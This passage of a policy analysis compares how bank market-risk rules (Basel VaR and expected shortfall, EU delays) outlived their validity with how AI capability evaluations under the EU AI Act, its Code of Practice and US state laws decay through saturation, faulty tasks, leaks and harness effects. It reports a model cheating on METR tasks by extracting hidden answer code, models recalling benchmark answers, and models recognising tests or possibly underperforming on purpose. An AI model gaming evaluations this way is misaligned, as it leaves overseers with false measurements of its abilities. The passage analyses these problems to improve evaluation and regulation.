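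The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had three months to object to the Commission's delegated regulation on market risk and could take another three (A&O Shearman, *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks*, 2026). They were still examining it on 3 August (Lovegrove, Born and Vester, *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations to support the implementation*, 2026). Even the extended period would end in early December.

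Later reports treat the relief as settled. On 1 October, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) described it as "granted in June", but that doesn't confirm that the regulation has come into force. If either institution did object, the new rules would apply from January without the multiplier, because the Commission can no longer delay them.

The Commission intends to propose legislation for permanent changes in the first quarter of 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA no-action letter and technical considerations to support implementation* (2026). *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that helps write bank rules, held a workshop in October on possible changes to the attribution test and the charge for defaults. *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB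 reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported in December that the Commission would probably drop a discount for the standardised approach, and that dealers wanted more credit for diversification across asset classes.

### Why the old method survived

Regulators' fear that their banks would lose business to foreign competitors best explains the timing. Big banks compete across borders for the same trades, so a regulator that raises capital requirements first may put its own banks at a disadvantage. EU law lets the Commission delay or soften the market risk rules for this reason, and the Commission used this power for both postponements and for the 2026 relief. Its argument doesn't depend on VaR being accurate, because every regulator can prefer the new method and still want another to adopt it first.

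Canada and Japan adopted the new system before the US and EU, so it is hard to argue that banks can't run it. The Japanese bank Nomura moved its interest rate desks to the new internal models and planned to add currency desks, according to the same Risk.net page. Canada and Japan may have had less to lose by going first, since US and EU banks compete more directly with one another in many markets.

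The new method had to produce results close to those of the old one, which also slowed the change. The Committee chose the 97.5% level for expected shortfall because it gives about the same answer as a 99% VaR under a normal distribution (2.34 standard deviations, against 2.33). This was a reasonable way to change the measure without changing the requirement for ordinary portfolios. But the Committee estimated that the whole 2016 package would raise market risk capital by about 40% on average, and its 2019 revision cut the increase to about 22%. The EU's multiplier cuts the increase to zero for banks that use it. Regulators can defend each adjustment as avoiding a sudden shock to banks, but a new method can't correct the old one's mistakes if it has to produce the same results.

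Banks' existing systems only partly explain why VaR stayed. Banks had spent years building it into their limits, reports and software, which gave them a reason to keep it. But once they had also built systems for the new rules, running both cost more than switching. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body for the derivatives industry, surveyed 31 banks for *Striking A Pragmatic Balance On EU Market Risk Capital* (2026). Sixteen wanted to move to the new rules in January 2027, and ISDA said that operating two frameworks at once was difficult. Some of these banks also expected their capital requirements to fall.

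The best technical argument for delay is that the replacement is flawed. The European Commission acknowledges that some trading desks fail the attribution test even though their models may be sound. This can happen when a desk hedges well, because its gains and losses are then close to zero and small differences between the two models can look large by comparison.

Another problem is that a bank can include a risk factor (an individual price or rate that its model uses) in its expected shortfall calculation only if it has found enough real prices for that factor in the past year. Factors that fail this test carry a separate and often much larger charge. Data companies could help more factors pass by pooling prices from many banks, but these services remain limited because few banks have adopted the new models. The lack of services in turn makes the models less attractive.

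To break this circle, the June regulation accepts a factor with only two verifiable prices in a year. In return, the bank must assume it will take longer to get out of the position. The assumed time is 250 days divided by the number of prices, generally rounded up to the next period on a fixed scale. Ten prices give 25 days, which is rounded up to 40. The change makes internal models cheaper to use, but it also lets banks estimate extreme losses from very little market data.

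Bautzer reported in October that the temporary relief had done little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe. If most banks choose the standardised approach instead, expected shortfall may replace VaR in the international standard without many banks using it to set their capital.

### The case for waiting, and its cost

The other 15 banks in ISDA's survey wanted a further delay so that countries could align their rules. They were larger on average and accounted for 57% of the group's risk-weighted assets for market risk, the measure of exposure from which regulators calculate capital. ISDA recommended a delay, but wanted banks that were ready to be allowed to switch in 2027. It argued that regulators needed time to correct badly calibrated rules, and that the system would be less consistent if each country had a different version.

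Banks also had money at stake. ISDA calculated that 14 of the 31 banks would need more capital under the new rules. Seven of those, which held 74% of the 14 banks' market risk assets, wanted a multiplier for each bank, updated regularly to cancel any increase. The Commission later adopted this approach. ISDA itself called a multiplier "a crude, non-risk sensitive measure". A multiplier can also give two banks with identical holdings different capital requirements, because their old VaR models may produce different results.

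The banks' complaint about calibration is credible because regulators in several countries have changed the same parts of the framework. Their argument for keeping total capital at the Basel 2.5 level is weaker, because a foreign competitor's lower requirement is not evidence of how much an EU bank could lose.

Some banks also put off major improvements to their VaR models until they knew when the new rules would start, according to Central Banking's *Value-at-risk models face neglect due to FRTB uncertainty*, written when the EU still planned to switch in January 2026. Waiting makes sense for an individual bank because an upgrade costs money, may need a supervisor's approval, and would improve a model the bank must soon retire. When the EU postponed the switch for another year, those banks had to rely for longer on models they had chosen not to improve. The article doesn't establish how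 many banks waited or how much accuracy they lost, but regulators could measure any loss by comparing backtest results at banks that upgraded with results at banks that waited.

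## What AI laws and codes require of capability evaluations

The 1996 Basel rules specified in detail how banks had to measure market risk. AI laws require developers of the most capable models to assess dangerous capabilities, but mostly let the developers choose the tests.

### The duty in the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Developers must evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) quotes this wording and calls the Act deliberately non-prescriptive, because it gives little guidance on what an evaluation should involve.

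The Act's requirements that a protocol be standardised and that it reflect the state of the art can conflict. A standardised protocol has to stay the same long enough for many developers to use it, but researchers may publish a better one a year after a standards body fixes it. A developer may then be unable to meet both requirements, and the Act doesn't specify which should take priority.

Developers can show that they comply by following an approved code of practice or a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Developers who follow neither have to convince the Commission that their own approach is adequate.

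### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the EU AI Act. But the Commission has promised to focus enforcement against signatories on whether they follow the Code, which makes signing attractive.

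Signatories to the Code agree to carry out "at least state-of-the-art model evaluations" with methods that suit the model and the risk. The Code's examples include benchmarks, red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) and uplift studies (which compare how well people do a task with and without a model's help), but developers don't have to use any of them. The Code does require open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour, so a fixed list of benchmarks is not enough.

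The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond the best practice that developers already accept, so wide use doesn't prove that a test is good enough. A developer may use a less advanced method only if that method can conclusively rule out the risk. For instance, if a model fails simple chemistry questions, its developer may not need an expensive uplift study to show that the model can't help someone make a chemical weapon.

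An appendix sets quality requirements for the tests:

- Results must be accurate within the test, give a good indication of how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible.
- Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They also have to reduce the risk that the model deliberately underperforms.
- Evaluators need enough time, computing power and access to the model. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
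- Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed.

These requirements describe the qualities of a good test but do not prescribe a particular test. The Code is more specific about protecting models from theft. Its security measures include 802.1X authentication, which controls access to a network, and encryption with at least 256-bit security, but a developer may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, much as a firm can under the customised approach in PCI DSS. Since the drafters named technical measures for security, they probably left the choice of evaluations open on purpose.

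### When a developer has to assess a model again

Each developer sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe this explanation no longer holds. The Code's examples include a development that would "materially undermine the external validity of model evaluations conducted" and a material improvement in evaluation methods. The update requires a new risk assessment, but the developer can keep any parts of the old one that are still appropriate.

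PCI DSS had no comparable rule for password expiry. If it had, firms might have had to reconsider the practice after the 2010 password study, long before version 4.0. The AI rule's weakness is that the developer decides, at least at first, whether new evidence is serious enough to require an update.

The Code also sets fixed review dates, which don't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

| What needs review | Who reviews it | Longest interval |
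|---|---|---|
| The developer's overall safety framework | Developer | 12 months |
| The Model Report for one of its most capable models | Developer | Six months, with exceptions |
| The Code itself | AI Office | Two years |

Developers can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. Two years between reviews of the Code is a long time in AI, but the delay matters less because the Code doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a developer can adopt a better evaluation without waiting for an amendment.

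In the preamble, Samwald and colleagues explicitly encourage alternatives, and they want others to consider adopting any approach that a developer can show achieves equal or better safety more efficiently. Developers must keep a record of why they chose a particular practice, in case the AI Office asks. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) points out that developers don't have to sign the code, because they can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods.

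### Tests by the Commission

Developers of new models have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, contains the detailed rules. The European Commission can demand access to a model's source code and its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. It can appoint outside experts to test the model, after checking them for conflicts of interest such as contracts with the developer in the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

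The regulation's rules on evaluations specify access and independence but no test, so officials can use different tests for different models. Officials can also make a developer switch off logging of their activity, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the test questions and train its next model on them. FIPS 140 laboratories, by contrast, follow published instructions that every vendor can read.

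The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the questions were about independent external evaluations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents. There seems to be no public decision yet on whether any developer's evaluations satisfy Article 55.

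### US state laws and voluntary guidance

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses capability thresholds and how it uses outside evaluators. It must also describe the developer's approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new models.

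SB 53 makes a developer's own commitments binding without setting a minimum standard for the tests. A developer can replace a test by changing its framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days, so the law is unlikely to keep an outdated test in use. But it may discourage developers from naming specific tests, because they can face a civil penalty for not following what they publish.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, it also relies mainly on frameworks that developers write themselves. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

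Other US commitments and guidance are not binding. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools, but El Filali and Bedar note that it does not define what counts as a sufficient evaluation. In January 2026 NIST published draft guidance on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark evaluations.

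### Does any law require a particular benchmark?

Article 55, the Code's evaluation measures, the Commission's rules for its own evaluations and SB 53 do not name a benchmark. El Filali and Bedar, who also looked at guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, found that regulators across jurisdictions required or expected evaluation but did not define concrete benchmarks, metrics or methods. The wording of these texts alone therefore could not keep a particular capability evaluation in use.

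The AI Act does fix one measure, the amount of computation used in training, although this isn't an evaluation. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). This threshold is a proxy for capability and could lose validity if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The Commission can change it without new legislation.

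### How an evaluation method could still become fixed

Firms and officials could settle on one method even if no law names it, as happened under some of the flexible rules Coglianese and colleagues discussed.

Reusing an earlier assessment has the most support in an existing text. Under the Code, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the developer can show that the largest is safe, it may be able to rely on that work for the smaller ones.

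The new model qualifies for a particular risk if:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from negligible differences or small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

The developer then doesn't need outside evaluators for that risk. If the new model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, it is also exempt from the six-month updates.

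This is sensible for a smaller version of a tested model, but it could preserve an old judgement for too long. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's full assessment. A later model qualifies once the developer has completed that assessment and the AI Office has received the report, which the office doesn't have to approve. The Code also seems to let a "similarly safe" model become the reference for the next one. If each new model scored one point higher than the last and the developer dismissed each increase as minor, the tenth successor would be ten points above the original. The other two conditions should stop a dangerous model from qualifying, but they depend on the developer's judgement. There seem to be no public figures on how often developers use the clause.

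Templates could also prolong the use of outdated evaluation methods, because a developer could easily keep a template's wording after better methods appear. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released an example framework for the Code with sample wording and blanks for developers to fill in. One section covers how to choose suitable evaluations and run them rigorously. METR cautioned that the document didn't necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework. The template's existence doesn't show that any developer has kept using its wording after better methods appeared.

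Another part of the Code, on who within a company is responsible for managing risk, provides better evidence that open wording can turn into a checklist. In October 2026, 15 months after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a detailed checklist for that measure. However, the report only makes recommendations, and the measure already listed arrangements that the AI Office would presume to be enough. A similar checklist for evaluations might help inexperienced developers, but others could treat it as all they have to do.

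Auditors may add to this pressure. Using the same procedure for every developer saves an auditor time and makes the work easier to defend. Illinois's annual audits will increase demand for such procedures. California's AB 1405, which sets up a registry of AI auditors, could make it easier for developers to find auditors, though the registry itself doesn't impose a test. This effect is still hypothetical for AI audits, but payment card assessors show how it can work in practice.

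Officials could have a similar effect by accepting one developer's method and criticising another's. Other developers would probably copy the accepted method, even if officials had meant to approve it for only one model. The requests of August 2026 show that the AI Office has begun to ask about evaluations, but it has not yet published a decision that developers could follow.

A harmonised standard would be harder to change. The AI Act presumes that developers who follow one have met the duties that the standard covers, so few developers would have much reason to use anything else. No harmonised standard for evaluating models with systemic risk seems to have been published. If standards bodies write one, its effect will depend partly on whether it specifies a particular test or only how to design and report tests. FIPS 140-3 shows how long a rule can keep citing an old edition of a standard.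 In California, SB 53's reference to national standards could give NIST's voluntary guidance more influence, but the law only requires developers to describe how they approach such standards.

A safe harbour could also lock in a testing method. An early 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers a defence in some lawsuits if a designated private body had certified their model. That body would have had considerable influence over which tests developers ran. The EU's Code offers weaker protection, since a signatory gets more predictable enforcement but can still be in breach of the Act. The Code's influence could still spread beyond Europe. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code might indicate which practices will shape global expectations.

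A government could refuse to buy AI models that lack a particular evaluation result, much as US agencies must refuse unvalidated cryptography. There seems to be no public example of a government doing this for dangerous capabilities.

### Should regulators standardise evaluations now?

Supporters of firmer common methods can point out that the Code lets each developer define its own risk levels and choose its tests, so two developers could both report that their models were below a dangerous level and mean different things.

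Naming the same benchmark wouldn't fully solve this. El Filali and Bedar explain that small differences in how evaluators format a prompt can substantially change a model's score. Evaluations of AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, may also leave out instructions the agent needs, such as where to save a file. If the scoring program looks for the file in a particular place, the test partly measures whether the model guesses the location. A common protocol would need to specify these details as well as the questions.

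Some campaigners are more concerned about whether anyone checks the results. Uuk's newsletter describes an open letter to EU leaders from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Officials could verify results without requiring every developer to use the same test, although a shared test would probably make verification cheaper.

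The main argument against standardising tests now is that they may not stay useful for long, because models can reach the top scores within months and the benchmarks may contain errors. El Filali and Bedar think regulators have held back partly because detailed rules would quickly become obsolete. Their paper's title calls for more standardised evaluation, but they don't propose new metrics. While the Code was being drafted, some in industry also objected that parts of it were too prescriptive and would lock in practices that were still changing. They had an interest in lighter obligations, but the history of password expiry and VaR makes their concern credible.

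Much of this disagreement depends on what regulators would standardise. A fixed set of questions gives the most comparable scores, but it is also the easiest for models to outgrow or be trained on. Common rules for running and reporting tests would be less restrictive, because a developer could replace a test and still follow the same reporting rules. The Code already has some rules of this kind. Developers must describe how they scored each evaluation and how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs.

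Common reporting rules seem the better choice for now. The AI Office usually needs to judge whether one model's risks are acceptable, so a valid test of that model is more useful to it than a ranking of developers. Comparable scores matter more when a developer claims that a new model is no riskier than an old one, but the developer can then run the same up-to-date tests on both.

The Commission could also keep a common set of questions secret and replace them regularly. That would give it comparable results and make it harder for developers to train on the answers. But outside researchers would then have trouble finding errors in the questions, and cryptographers' experience with Dual EC shows how valuable outside scrutiny of an official method can be.

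## How quickly capability evaluations lose validity

Most capability evaluations use fixed tasks and scoring methods, while the models keep changing. An evaluation can lose validity when models get nearly everything right, when tasks prove faulty or their answers leak into training data, when scores depend heavily on the software around the model, or when models detect that they are being tested. Several well-known evaluations had at least one of these problems within a year of their launch.

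### Reaching the top of the scale

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes them. Suppose two models pass the easiest 90 tasks in a test of 100, but one passes three of the remaining ten and the other passes six. They score 93 and 96. The difference comes entirely from those ten tasks, so a couple of faulty ones could account for most of it.

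Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this with a simple model:

validity = sum over all tasks of weight × φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is largest when its input is zero, so a task is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. As capability rises, more tasks become too easy and contribute almost nothing. Exposure, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far developers or models already know the task. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing a task rises at an increasing rate with its difficulty, because few experts can write the harder ones.

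*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), says that leading benchmarks usually saturate in under two years. Language models drafted most of the report, and researchers checked it. Some tests have gone from useful to saturated between one model and the next. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on the security benchmark ExploitBench, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100%, according to OpenAI figures that the software developer Simon Willison collected. On the harder ExploitGym, the two models scored 30.3% and 42.4%, so that test was still far from saturated.

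### METR's 16-hour ceiling

METR tries to avoid a fixed maximum score by measuring how long a task a model can complete, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

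The scale has no formal upper limit, but few tasks are long enough to test its upper range. METR launched an enlarged set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January (METR, 2026). In its February progress report, METR already called the set "nearly saturated" and said it needed still longer tasks (METR, 2026). The Decoder reported that only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more. With five tasks, changing one result moves the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. On 8 May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

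Small choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model in March, the time horizons of recent AI models fell by up to 20%, while those of older ones changed less.

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bigger problem, because it often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal how METR would test the final one. METR (2026) had detected a lower rate of cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. The estimate for Sol depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

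| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as equal to doing the work. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

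METR published a new set of evaluations on 20 November. The full title of the post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' results useful. Tasks of this kind are far from saturated, but people have to judge the answers, which is slower and harder to standardise than scoring them with a program.

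Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR's earlier chart showed a doubling about every four months. These rates give a rough idea of what a lasting test would need:

1. Two years contain six doublings of four months each.
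2. Six doublings multiply the time horizon by 2^6, or 64.
3. If the best models can now do 40-hour tasks, a test that is still informative in two years needs tasks of about 2,560 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

At 3.6 months the multiple is about 100. The trend may slow, and the 40-hour starting point is second-hand. But if the trend continues, models could complete tasks of that length before METR had finished timing people on them.

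### SWE-bench: faulty tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each task comes from a problem that programmers have already solved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix. Its answer passes if it satisfies hidden tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that nothing else has broken.

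OpenAI found many faulty tasks in the original 2023 version of SWE-bench, so it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 good ones, which it released in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connected the benchmark to safety because a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own was a key part of one of the risk levels in OpenAI's safety framework.

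In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) reported serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

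Of the 82 faulty tasks, 49 had tests that were too strict. One task's tests required a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the description, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The other seven had various faults.

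If no model could solve any of the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%, barely above the actual record. But some models could exceed this limit unfairly by recalling information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions, and Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

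Strict tests make models look less capable than they are, while leaked answers make them look more capable. The audit didn't show how far the two faults cancel out for any one model. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had launched in September 2025 as harder and more resistant to leaks.

OpenAI retracted that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automated filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined these more closely, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken. A separate review, in which five engineers checked each task, found 249 broken.

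The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, the top model must have passed some faulty ones. Some faulty tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The true number of faulty tasks may be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through.

Other organisations had also been moving to SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the research group would use it on its public dashboard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped the benchmark before OpenAI's retraction, after finding that some models copied answers from the projects' records of past changes.

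OpenAI has an interest in which tests people use. The Decoder pointed out in February that leaked answers can make a company's rivals look better, which gives the company a reason to retire the test. But outsiders can check OpenAI's published examples against the open-source code, and in July OpenAI was correcting its own advice.

Faulty tasks are common in other tests of AI agents. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a preprint that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular tests. In one set of airline booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. Such faults are getting easier to find because AI models can now read thousands of tasks and attempts. This may partly explain why OpenAI found the problems in SWE-bench Pro within a year of its launch.

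### Two scores on one day

A model needs a harness to take an interactive test. The harness is the software that presents the test, passes on the model's answers and controls what information the model keeps between steps. Changing the harness can affect the score more than changing the model.

ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the day of the model's release (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% for $19,000 with the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's internal reasoning between steps and condenses long sessions.

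TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted doing the same. The fair comparison between the two models is 62.7% with 7.8%, still a very large gain. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, critics also objected that rival developers couldn't use the Provider Adapter.

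The Standard harness is better for a regulator who wants to rank models, because every developer gets the same one. The higher score is more relevant for judging danger, since someone misusing a model will choose whatever software works best. A rule that required one harness to keep scores comparable could therefore understate what a model can do, and the error would grow as developers improved the software around their models.

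### Models that recognise tests

A test is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. It might behave more carefully than usual, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills. The score would then show how the model behaves in tests, which may differ from how it behaves with real users.

A new model may recognise a test that its predecessor couldn't, so an evaluation can lose validity even if its tasks are sound and haven't leaked. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation it was in. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra "showed more signs of evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. Neither observation shows how much any score changed.

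### What common benchmarks never covered

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examined how well popular benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. It took 13 capabilities, such as hacking, and nine tendencies, such as making up facts, from the Code. It used six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. Major AI companies commonly used five of them, and the sixth, Humanity's Last Exam, was newer and harder.

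Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, noting which capabilities or tendencies each one tested. The researchers tried three AI models on the same sample and chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed most closely with the experts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. The researchers then used it to label all the questions.

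| What a question tests | Questions |
|---|---|
| Making up facts | 104,640 |
| Hacking | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear knowledge | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

The agreement scores make the exact counts for rare topics look more certain than they are. At the rate in the table, a random sample of 597 questions would contain about 0.1 questions on hacking, so the experts' sample could hardly test whether Gemini recognised them. Even the large counts are too high, because the study treats a wrong answer to many ordinary factual questions as a sign of making things up. The zeros are more believable, since an exam question can't easily test whether a model would evade oversight.

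The choice of benchmarks limits what the study shows about AI companies. The study left out coding benchmarks and also SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used, according to the researchers' own survey. It also didn't cover private or specialised tests such as METR's, whose November evaluations deal directly with AI research. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies use such tests, and their only conclusion, that public benchmarks are not enough on their own, is well supported. The benchmarks in the study were never valid for the risks they miss, so these gaps are not a result of ageing, and a developer that replaces an old popular benchmark with a new one may not close them.

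### Evaluation life and rule revision

The table compares how long four evaluations lasted before a serious public problem with how long regulators took to revise their rules.

| Evaluation or rule | Start | End | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | May 2026: warning about results above 16 hours | 3 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026: 99.9% with one harness | 6 months |
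| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | July 2026: OpenAI retracts its recommendation | 10 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026: OpenAI stops reporting scores | 18 months |
| EU Code of Practice | One review | Next review | Up to 2 years |
| FIPS 140-2 | 2001 | 2019: FIPS 140-3 replaces it as the current standard | 18 years |
| Basel value-at-risk rules | January 1996 | January 2016: Committee adopts expected shortfall | 20 years |

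The comparison is rough. The evaluations' end dates mark different kinds of problem, and none means that the test had become useless. ARC-AGI-3 could still separate models in the Standard harness. SWE-bench had its strict tests from the start, so its scores were misleading well before OpenAI said so. These four evaluations are also well known partly because they ran into trouble. A rule can also keep a sound method for decades, as with AES.

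Still, all four evaluations had problems in less time than the longest gap between reviews of the Code. If a regulator had started drafting a rule around any of these tests on the day it came out, and had taken as long as NIST took with its latest password revision, the test would have had problems before the rule was final. The Code avoids this because it doesn't name a specific test.

### What a saturated test can still show

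One objection is that regulators need to know whether a model can do something dangerous, not how the best models rank. A model that passes every task in a hacking test has shown that it can do those tasks, and saturation doesn't weaken that evidence.

The objection is right about rules that require a developer to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain level of skill, because a perfect score on a sound test at that level is enough to trigger the requirement. An old test can also screen weaker models with little effort, as the EU Code allows when a simple method is enough to rule out a risk.

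How much an aging test can still show depends on why it has aged. Leaked answers, or scoring that accepts incomplete work, make a high score weak evidence of skill. A low score is weak evidence of safety if the tests reject correct answers, the harness is poor or the model underperforms on purpose. Saturation is therefore much less of a problem than leaked answers for a test used as a tripwire.

A saturated test can't show how far a model exceeds the level the test measures, or that the model remains below a higher level. This matters for the Code's "similarly safe" clause, which relies partly on light-weight benchmarks. If the older model scores 100%, every later model meets the benchmark condition, however much more capable it is. Two models that both score 100% on ExploitBench might differ widely on ExploitGym. The AI Office could therefore ask developers to compare scores only on tests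 the older model had not saturated.

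## Loss data: why errors in AI evaluations are harder to detect

People found the faults in SWE-bench and METR's tests by examining tasks and scores. In the older regimes, people could sometimes also find errors by comparing a method's predictions with loss data, the records of real harm or failure. Such records hardly exist for the worst harms from AI, so an evaluation could be wrong for a long time before anyone noticed.

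To discredit a method by its outcomes, critics need four things:

1. a prediction that someone stated in advance, precisely enough that it could turn out wrong
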